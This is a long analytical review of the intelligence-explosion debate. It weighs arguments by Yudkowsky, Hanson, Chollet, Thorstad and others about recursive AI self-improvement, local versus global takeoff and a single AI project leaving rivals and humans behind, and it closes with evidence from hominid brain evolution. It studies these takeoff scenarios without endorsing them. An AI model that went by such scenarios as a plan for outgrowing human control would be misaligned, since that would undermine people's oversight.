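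Yudkowsky also took seriously the possibility that an AI could contribute little to its own improvement until it can do real computer science, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, people would have to do nearly all the work up to that point.

His upper limit for where an explosion would begin is an AI as able as von Neumann that thinks faster and follows many lines of thought at once. If it couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either, so any possible explosion should have started by then. His median estimate was well above a better compiler and well below this upper limit, but he said he had based it mostly on ignorance. The upper limit doesn't show that an explosion is possible.

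### Gains without self-improvement

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. The program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

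He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that lets a program learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. The result supports his view that skill can rise above the human level, at least in Go. It supports his view of reinvestment much less, because DeepMind's researchers designed the program, and becoming much better at Go did not make it any better at designing AI.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level would improve itself rapidly to superintelligence. He also thought AI might improve greatly before reaching that level through more computing and longer training alone. He wrote that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. In 2013 he had expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware, though he warned that someone might start an intelligence explosion by running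 a promising design on 100,000 times as much computing power.

It is harder to argue that an AI can improve itself without new chip factories if progress depends on more computing power. If each step needs ten times as much as the last, a project can rent enough for one or two steps but then has to wait for more chips.

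## The case that growth stays gradual and shared

Robin Hanson thinks no single AI project is likely to outgrow all the others, partly because projects depend on their suppliers. A project that has to wait for new chips, for example, shares its gains with the companies that make them. Hanson still thinks the world economy could come to double in weeks or months, with a great many firms producing that growth together. He gave less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI will go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%, according to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in their book.

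### Growth modes

In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson described history as long periods of steady growth, each ended by a rare jump to a faster mode. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these, he thought another jump was perhaps already overdue. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in between a week and a month. In 1998 he had estimated a slower doubling time of between a month and a year. The economy now doubles in roughly fifteen years, so even a monthly doubling would mean growth about 180 times as fast.

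In *Foom Debate, Again*, a 2013 post, Hanson narrowed the list of jumps in growth to humans, farming and industry. He denied that any hidden law makes such jumps alike and claimed only a "useful, if weak" starting estimate. The jumps are very rare, later ones spread their gains more equally than earlier ones, and all of them seem to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Over the same few million years, dozens of other influences on growth came and went without causing a lasting jump. Hanson granted that an AI able to redesign minds on purpose would be new, but he thought one new influence was unlikely to cause an explosion without some reason to think it unusually strong.

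The trend towards equality rests on only three cases and has another possible explanation. Farming and industry did not change human brains, so neighbouring peoples could copy the plough and the steam engine, whereas chimpanzees could not copy human brains and fell far behind. If the trend depends on whether rivals can copy the improvement, an AI with a secret new design is more like the first humans than the first factories. Hanson disagrees because he thinks humans pulled ahead mainly by accumulating culture.

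Hanson also used this history to reinterpret the danger from AI. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reproduces his reply to the 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He argued that values change faster when human capacities grow faster, so people increasingly live to see powerful descendants whose values they dislike. On this view, AIs are the next such descendants. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until somebody could give a machine stable, desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism" because it would require every team to agree on good values, or the first successful team to adopt them and then stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would need, though he allowed that it was one of the options. The person who reposted the reply objected that a computer virus could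 also be called our descendant, and that this would be no reason to treat it like a child. Hanson's argument does need a further reason to think that AIs would resemble children in the ways that matter.

### Tools, content and small insights

After debating Yudkowsky in person in 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If one team found a powerful insight and built an AI around it, the AI might find the next insight sooner than all other teams combined, rebuild itself, and continue until it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. Hanson did not count fast chips or editable code as such insights, because every competing AI team would have them.

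He thought such insights were rare. Engelbart's tools had needed thousands of small insights, and studies of innovation likewise find that most value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He attributed most successes in AI to cheaper hardware, which let people run old methods with more computing power. He attributed recent successes to better ways of combining many small contributions, as in IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He therefore expected a superintelligence to owe its abilities mainly to large amounts of knowledge and computing power.

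Hanson's favourite attempt to build such a stock was Cyc, Doug Lenat's large database of everyday knowledge. Lenat believed that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. He may be right, but someone who thinks architecture matters more could explain any disappointing design in the same way, by saying that the right one has yet to be found.

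Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) reproduces a paragraph in which Hanson raises fifteen objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Hanson compared brains to cities and ecosystems, where many good details matter more than the overall plan. He also denied that a few geniuses produce most research progress, or that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work. He likened the idea of one small team quickly overtaking the world to a comic-book plot about a supervillain in a secret laboratory. One reader complained that the works Hanson cited supported his claims much less strongly than his wording implied, and Muehlhauser agreed.

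Hanson's best argument compares firms with nations. In *How Different AGI Software*, written after computers had begun to beat strong Go players, he accepted that a small, secretive team can transform a single product. But a nation combines the work of many firms, so one invention barely changes its growth, and shutting out foreign ideas would badly hurt it. Hanson uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. Its range of abilities would be closer to a nation's than to a firm's, so he expects many teams to build it, with much sharing and no one far ahead.

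A reader of the post gave the example of Arimaa, a board game at which a program had recently beaten the best human. The program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. These gains fit Hanson's view, though they come from one program in one game.

The comparison with nations assumes that many different abilities require many separate innovations. People are a counterexample, since the same brain can learn chemistry or plumbing. If one method of learning could acquire most skills, a single improvement to it would help with all of them. Hanson asked those who expect this to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that some kind of AI program advances in larger and more general steps than other software. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would also change his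 mind if he saw single innovations greatly improve a system's performance, or evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains.

*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that very large jumps, broadly useful techniques and long-kept secrets are each quite rare. But as one reader pointed out, an AI's ability to improve itself could produce a jump that was both large and broad, so one can't simply multiply the probabilities to conclude that all three together are extremely unlikely.

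### Which past to reason from

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what counts as a good reason for a forecast. Hanson wrote in 2008 that new concepts are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to remote ones. For AI he recommends the economics of growth, because economists have long studied how large systems become better at almost everything. He distrusted Yudkowsky's concept of "optimization power" because it rested on a handful of events, most of them too long ago for reliable evidence.

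He calls his method the outside view, a term from psychology. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. Picturing this year's shopping in detail makes them more optimistic and less accurate. For the same reason, people planning a project often forecast it less accurately than experienced outsiders do.

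Yudkowsky answered with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, called the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the underlying causes that a new policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call these causes microfoundations.

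For Yudkowsky, Moore's Law is a curve of this kind, because it records how fast human engineers have improved chips. He imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people. In about 21 hours, each could do as much thinking as one person could between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. It is hard to believe that they would still need eighteen months to double the power of a chip. When Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil about his chart, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

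The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust the old trend, but not a way to predict what will replace it. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he thought Hanson was claiming to know too much. He argued that nobody should be able to say that the economy will double in a month to a year under the next growth mode. He noticed that this argument was itself suspicious, since it amounts to "I don't know, so you can't know either!"

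Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different class of past events. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has yet come true. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and knew no way to settle it. People also disagree about microfoundations, but he thought they could at least check proposed causes against evidence. He expected the outside view to work for this year's shopping, which closely resembles last year's, and to fail for something that differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another.

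Hanson replied that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He wanted people to start with categories that researchers had already found useful and use them to judge how unusual self-improving AI would be. But those researchers studied economies run by human brains. If the dispute is about the effect of changing those brains, their categories may not cover it.

Hanson's model of copied human minds leaves out better-designed minds. He defends the model by saying that leaving a factor out doesn't mean calling it negligible. But this omission means the model's doubling times can't show that better-designed minds would add little.

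### One leader or many

Yudkowsky distinguished a global takeoff, in which improvements spread among many AIs that grow together, from a local takeoff, in which one project leaves the others behind. He illustrated the global case with China, which could easily import knowledge that other countries had already produced. In 2013 its economy was growing at about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia. He illustrated the local case with chimpanzees, which could not import genes from early humans and so fell further behind.

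A global takeoff is more likely than a local one if there are many projects, if their AIs are similar enough to exchange improvements, and if inventors earn more by selling a discovery than by keeping it secret. A local takeoff is more likely if every AI stores what it knows in its own way, so that relearning from raw data is easier than copying a rival's skills. Yudkowsky also thought it mattered whether a very large AI could still act as one agent or would split into parts with goals of their own.

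High returns can outweigh most of this. Suppose two projects grow equally fast, with one seven days ahead. If ability doubles every fifteen years, the leader is less than 0.1% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is about 18% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as able and could stop its rivals from growing. Yudkowsky gave the extreme example, which he did not find plausible, of a trick that yields superintelligence within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would gain more by using it than by selling it. The only exception he allowed was that large minds might inevitably split up, which he doubted.

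Hanson can accept this arithmetic but deny that one project could grow so fast without everyone else's inventions. He can also argue that secrets leak. But in an economy that doubles every month, as he forecasts, a firm three months behind the leader would be one-eighth as productive, so the gains would stay shared only if rivals copied one another much faster than they do now.

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, mostly because he expected high returns. But open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their developers shared code, had made him significantly more willing to consider a global takeoff possible. He also warned that a global takeoff need not include people, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. AIs could trade improvements with one another while humans stayed poor, as a country can when it keeps out foreign investment.

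### AlphaGo Zero and the language models

AlphaGo Zero gave Hanson and Yudkowsky a specific case to argue about in 2017. Hanson had expected an AI firm to depend on components from a large market of specialists. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky emphasised how little the program needed from anyone else. DeepMind had replaced two neural networks with one, removed the hand-made features and run the result on four of Google's specialised chips. Yudkowsky thought that if other companies could not copy it, they lacked either the chips or DeepMind's skill in using published ideas.

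Hanson answered that computer science has always produced simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. A simple tool's design can matter a great deal, but programmers solve most problems by combining many tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought human-level AI would need more than simple tools and, at past rates of progress, might take centuries. He granted that neither view was easy to disprove, and said the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be.

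In a comment on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of Yudkowsky's argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. A simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, even on tasks nobody had specially trained it for. This counts against Hanson's expectation that people would have to assemble broad ability from many separate tools, and his estimate of centuries now looks much too long.

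But GPT-3 also fits what he wrote in 2011 about knowledge and computing power. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Whether it is a simple system depends on whether one counts the fairly short program that trained it or the 175 billion numbers it learned. Google researchers had published its basic design in 2017.

The industry of 2025 and 2026 matches parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell models of broadly similar ability, and rivals have usually matched a new model within months. Other developers release models that anyone can download. As Hanson predicted, no small team has pulled far ahead of the rest. But a few companies spend billions on a few general-purpose models, and there is little of the trade in specialised parts that he expected. These companies publish little about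 how they train their best models, and each trains its own instead of installing a rival's skills. Both are among Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says AI became a bit more useful every month for years, which sounds like Hanson's steady growth. An update adds that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, calls such an explosion probably the most controversial premise, even among people who seriously worry about superintelligence. The small gaps between companies are good evidence about competition while people do most of the research, but by the Lucas critique they are much weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do it.

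## The case that returns run out

In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of no long, serious defence of the view that returns on cognitive reinvestment fade. François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras deep-learning library, published one as an essay in 2017. The philosopher David Thorstad circulated another as a paper in 2022, and *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2024.

Sceptics often conflate three claims. The mildest is that returns fall, so that each improvement takes more work than the last. A stronger claim is that they fall fast enough to stop growth or slow it until it hardly matters. The strongest is that growth stops near the human level. Returns can fall and still allow an explosion if r is above 1, because a system's research ability then rises faster than the difficulty of improving it. Growth could also stop for good at a level far above any human. Ord notes that self-improvement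 might only multiply the speed of progress, without exploding or stalling.

### Whether minds can be general

Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017) that every intelligence suits a particular situation, such as being an octopus or being human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He concluded that improving an agent's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, because its body and environment have to develop too.

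Yudkowsky replied within two weeks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives universes without any patterns as much weight as universes with them, and ours has patterns. He illustrated this with ways of predicting coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is accurate only for coins with that bias, while Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias of any coin within a few hundred flips. A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only conclude that heads comes up a third of the time. Each predictor handles more real-world situations than the one before. So one mind can be more general than another even if no mind is good at everything. Humans, for example, are more general than octopuses and have walked on the Moon.

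This answers the argument from the theorem. Yudkowsky also granted that any mind needs some experience of a new situation, but denied that it needs a lot. His evidence was AlphaGo Zero's three days of practice, which is weaker support because Go is a closed system.

Chollet also cited the AI of 2017, which could do only narrow tasks such as playing Go or classifying images, but this evidence is now out of date. He later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test this. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him describing the first version as the most basic possible test of coping with unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on that version. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it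 reported that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7% on a newer, interactive version that people solve completely. The best score on the newer version had been about 0.5% in the spring.

Sceptics can therefore no longer argue that each machine is confined to one task. But people made these gains using a great deal of computing power, so the scores are not evidence that an AI can improve itself with few resources.

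### What the cleverest people achieve

Chollet argued that if brains determined what people could do, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have nearly the same brain. Von Neumann's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. We can therefore learn little about the best possible mind from the best human, just as we can't learn whether humans can build a rocket from the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build one.

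Yudkowsky applied the same test to several of Chollet's other arguments. Chollet had suggested that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that this may be why people with very high IQs are more prone to some mental illnesses. Yudkowsky asked why this wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. The test works well against the claim that growth must stop near the human level, because an argument that also rules out humans must be wrong. It works less well against doubts about speed, since humans took millions of years to evolve from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

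The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, published in Bet On It. He observed that clever adults don't get cleverer as they age, and neither do people who spend their lives studying intelligence, and asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" But engineers can copy an AI, change its code and train it again, while psychologists cannot rewrite their own neurons. Caplan also argued that self-reinforcing processes always level off eventually, though this is a problem for an intelligence explosion only if it happens early. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind eventually runs out of atoms and energy, but he adds that nobody could survive a supernova even though it isn't infinitely hot.

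### Civilisation and the pace of science

Chollet thought that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. No person could build an AI alone, and he expected civilisation to need centuries to build a superhuman one. He inferred that this AI would be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky restated the premise as a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has got after great effort. Chess and Go programs are counterexamples, so a sceptic has to explain why the rule would still hold for designing AI. One possible explanation is that AI research requires large experiments on scarce chips.

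Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky responded by asking what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. Computers a thousand times faster, with ordinary researchers, might speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. These guesses suggest he expects bottlenecks to absorb most of the gain. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Both therefore think that returns fall, but they disagree about how large the remaining returns are.

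Chollet's main evidence was that science has progressed roughly linearly despite exponentially growing effort. He argued that physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but again blamed human bureaucracies, offering no evidence for this in his reply. He also noted that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's statement that no complex system does so. But a growing number of people may explain that growth, as with Moore's Law.

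In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) had already built a model to explain linear progress. He gave each of 100 possible discoveries in a field a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each chooses the most valuable discoveries they can make with that effort. Over 100 simulated runs, the first researcher gained 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet read this as an exponential decline, although the drop is 61% at the first step and only 21% at the next. Some decline is inevitable in this model because the stock of discoveries is finite.

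Chollet then modelled a self-improving AI. Its knowledge makes each new discovery quicker, but each discovery adds a fixed fraction less knowledge than the last. Its total knowledge and speed therefore approach limits, and progress falls towards zero unless somebody supplies exponentially more computing power. This is a clear example of returns falling fast enough to stop growth, but the result depends on the assumption that discoveries lose value at a constant rate. The model also doesn't determine how high the limits are, and Chollet allowed that growth might be exponential at first. He had no data for the model and told readers to take it as "something you've read on a random blog".

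### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He questions only the singularity hypothesis itself, which he defines as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people.

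Exponential growth may be too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years. Defenders therefore usually assume growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, which is 18 months away in one of Bostrom's models. Like Davidson and colleagues, Thorstad warns against trusting such curves, using the example of world population, which was projected to become infinite by 2026 in a famous 1960 model.

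Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

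His remaining reasons are bottlenecks, physical limits and the weak link between hardware and ability. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but not the rest, the whole algorithm would run at most ten times faster. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and dense circuits overheat. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

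None of these five reasons implies that growth will stop near the human level. The pond and the drug figures are good evidence that returns fall. The bottleneck argument implies a cap on research speed, but research that went ten times faster would still make a decade's progress in a year. Physical limits guarantee that growth ends somewhere, though we can infer little from transistors about how much better software could get. The hardware argument, like any claim about linear gains, depends on the unit of measurement.

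Thorstad also answers Chalmers, who had argued that a small advantage in ability over the average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern continues through many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without having his gift for design.

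Bostrom listed several ways in which an AI might become easy to improve. Engineers could simplify an emulated brain, give the system more to read or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible, but sees no reason to think the gains would last. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, which Thorstad thinks only restates the hope without giving evidence for it. He also objects that Bostrom's use of Moore's Law assumed constant research effort, when effort had risen about eighteenfold.

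Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The later word suits his arguments better, because they show that Chalmers and Bostrom have not proved their case. He goes further by writing that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", although he admits that his reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible.

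The mathematician David Sumpter had taken a harder line in 2013, calling arguments about an intelligence explosion "nonsense" for lack of data to test them. He compared the explosion with a much easier goal, a person-sized robot that could walk for two minutes in a light wind. Olle Häggström (2013) replied in *No nonsense* that a much harder task need not be much less likely to succeed. Having finished the same half marathon 16 times out of 16, he gave himself a 97% chance of finishing the next one and a 99.5% chance of completing its first 500 metres. Sumpter answered that he had meant only that too many models fit the data for anyone to give a probability. Robots have since gone well beyond Sumpter's two-minute walk, and a humanoid robot finished a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025.

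### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad had written on his blog that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace must slow even when AIs do all the research. A reader of *Summary*, a digest of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this doesn't follow. The pace slows only if r is below 1, meaning that the work needed more than doubles with each doubling of ability. The eighteenfold rise in work that Thorstad cites for chips was spread over about twenty doublings, so on average the work needed rose by far less than a factor of two per doubling.

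The reader noted that the paper avoids this mistake. But the paper warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds, without mentioning that the researchers' ability also compounds.

The same reader questioned whether the claim is extraordinary. Some analyses find that the world economy has grown faster than exponentially over the long run, so one could see further acceleration as part of an old pattern. That would make rapid economic growth less surprising, but it is only indirect evidence about machine intelligence.

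Thorstad acknowledges that Epoch AI and others have built models that conflict with his conclusion. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, he complained that critics more often retreat to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, which drops both accelerating growth and the vast gap between machines and people. He considers this a different claim that needs its own discussion.

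Some defenders make weaker claims than the ones he attacks. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, describes the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but still presents it as credible that self-improvement could change what AI can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

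Another reader of the summary asked why growth would have to last, since a few days of it might be enough. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a brief acceleration would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader answered that the break would come when humans were no longer the smartest agents and no longer controlled their own future. If so, growth could slow soon after passing the human level and still have most of the consequences that people worry about. To rule this out, a sceptic has to show that growth stops near the human level, and the main evidence for that is what people have achieved with brains that nobody could redesign.

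## What the growth of the hominid brain shows

Natural selection reshaped our ancestors' brains over several million years, and Yudkowsky used this history to argue that improving a mind did not get steeply harder on the way up to human intelligence. Hominids, his term for the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees (most anthropologists now say "hominins"), started with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. Human brains are about four times as large. He drew one argument from the size of this increase and another from its speed.

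### Why a more efficient brain could have shrunk

An animal can spend a unit of energy on its brain, its immune system, its muscles or its young. If an extra unit did more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals that shifted energy to the immune system would leave more descendants. The shift would continue over generations until an extra unit did about as much good in both. Yudkowsky therefore assumed that in a species near equilibrium, each extra unit of energy adds about the same reproductive fitness wherever the body spends it.

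Suppose that a mutation then improves the brain's wiring, so it can do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If the animal already outwits the deer it hunts, and thinking harder would not catch it any more deer, the saved energy is more useful elsewhere and the brain should shrink. It should also shrink if extra neurons add hardly any thinking. But if more thinking would still lead to more food or offspring, each unit of energy the brain uses now yields more of them than before, and the brain should grow. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

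Hominid brains came to use more energy as they grew. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, while other vertebrates' brains use 2% to 10%. Yudkowsky concluded from this growth that better algorithms had made larger brains more worth having, and that neither the fitness gained from thinking nor the thinking gained from neurons had fallen off sharply. When he announced his report, he offered this argument as a sample of its new ideas, but warned that the growth is not direct evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

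A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose the amount of thinking is the brain's energy use multiplied by its efficiency, and each unit of energy reduces fitness by the same amount. If the fitness benefit is the logarithm of the amount of thinking, doubling the efficiency adds the same benefit at every brain size, so the best size stays the same. If the benefit is the square root of the amount of thinking, doubling the efficiency doubles the best size. If the benefit is already close to a ceiling, the best size falls.

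If better algorithms caused the hominid brain's growth, the returns on thinking must have diminished more slowly than logarithmic returns do, at least up to the size of a human brain. The fizzle scenario assumes logarithmic returns, but those are returns in an AI's ability, while the returns here are in an animal's fitness.

In the same model, though, a brain with logarithmic returns also grows fourfold if thinking becomes four times as valuable or energy becomes four times as easy to get, even if its algorithms don't improve. The argument therefore depends on what made the brain grow.

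### What made the brain grow

Yudkowsky credited algorithms because he thought a larger brain alone would have evolved much faster. But brain cell counts show little sign of a new design. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain has about as many cells, and uses about as much energy, as one would expect of a primate brain of its size. Humans have 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Gorillas and orangutans have 9 billion and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*.

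Neuroscientists disagree about the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the whole human brain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) argues that nobody can properly justify the current estimates, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure and the counting method behind it. The ratio between species matters more here than the total, and no plausible correction would raise the ratio of cortical neurons from two and a half to a hundred.

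The change that enlarged the brain may also have been simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to timing, because the fast growth of the fetal brain continues into early infancy. A few genetic regulators control this timing. These findings make it easier to believe that human ancestors mostly acquired more of an existing kind of brain. They do not refute Yudkowsky, because neuron counts do not show how the neurons connect, and two computers with the same kind of chip can run very different programs.

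Hominids may have been able to grow larger brains because they had more energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that they overcame an energy limit that still constrains brain size in the other great apes. But more energy would have let other organs grow too, so it can't fully explain why the brain's share of the energy budget rose. Something must also have made thinking a better use of energy than it had been for hominids' ancestors.

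González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to identify what made the human brain grow. They modelled a female who divides her energy at each age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills for obtaining food, so a larger brain can eventually recover the energy it uses. They based the brain's energy needs on measurements and varied the situations in which she used her skills. She could face nature alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or team up with a partner against another pair.

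The mix of challenges that came closest to producing the brain and body size of modern humans was about 60% facing nature alone, 30% facing it with a partner and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. More cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, brains and bodies of human size evolved only when the returns on skill diminished slowly, so that a young person who already had some skills still became markedly better at obtaining food by learning more. They suggest that culture may have kept the returns up by giving people more to learn. They also used the same energy costs of learning and memory for all six species of *Homo* in the model, so brains reached human size without learning more efficiently. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the returns on thinking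 stayed high, but it also means that better algorithms aren't needed to explain the growth.

Two later papers question whether brains settle at the size where every use of energy is equally rewarded. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, added the course of evolution to the model. In this version, natural selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. When food is hard to obtain and learning remains beneficial, mutations that enlarge the brain tend to increase the number of follicles too, so larger brains evolve as a by-product. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report that brains slightly smaller than the model's human-sized ones would raise fitness but do not evolve, because genes in the model do not control brain size directly.

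The by-product result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so brain size could not directly affect fitness. The model also gets some of the history wrong. Its *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, has a brain that swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram, and its Neanderthal brains reach full size much earlier than they do in the fossils. Other work, including *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), assumes or infers direct selection for brains. In any case, Yudkowsky needed only rough equality between the uses of energy, and a brain that is slightly too large is a small departure from it.

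### How much size adds

Brain size alone seems to add little to intelligence among living people. Yudkowsky cited a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ, which now looks too high because later, larger studies put it nearer 0.2. At 0.2, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3 points higher on average, and brain size would account for 4% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% at 0.3. Yudkowsky already thought other factors mattered much more. Von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person without needing a brain twice as large.

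Brains also stopped growing. Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours, so the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies was probably not what limited human brains to their present size. Yudkowsky inferred that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts our species' average brain volume at 1,499 ml at its peak, late in the Old Stone Age, and treats a later shrinkage as fact, though some anthropologists doubt this. If brains did shrink, people need not have become less intelligent, because better wiring could do the same thinking in a smaller brain. But by the Jevons argument, this would mean that the thinking gained from extra neurons was no longer worth growing them.

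A brain made of neurons may also become less efficient beyond a certain size. *Evolution of the human brain* puts that size at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present volume. A computer need not have the same limit, since its signals can travel much faster than a neuron's.

### Whether progress slowed down

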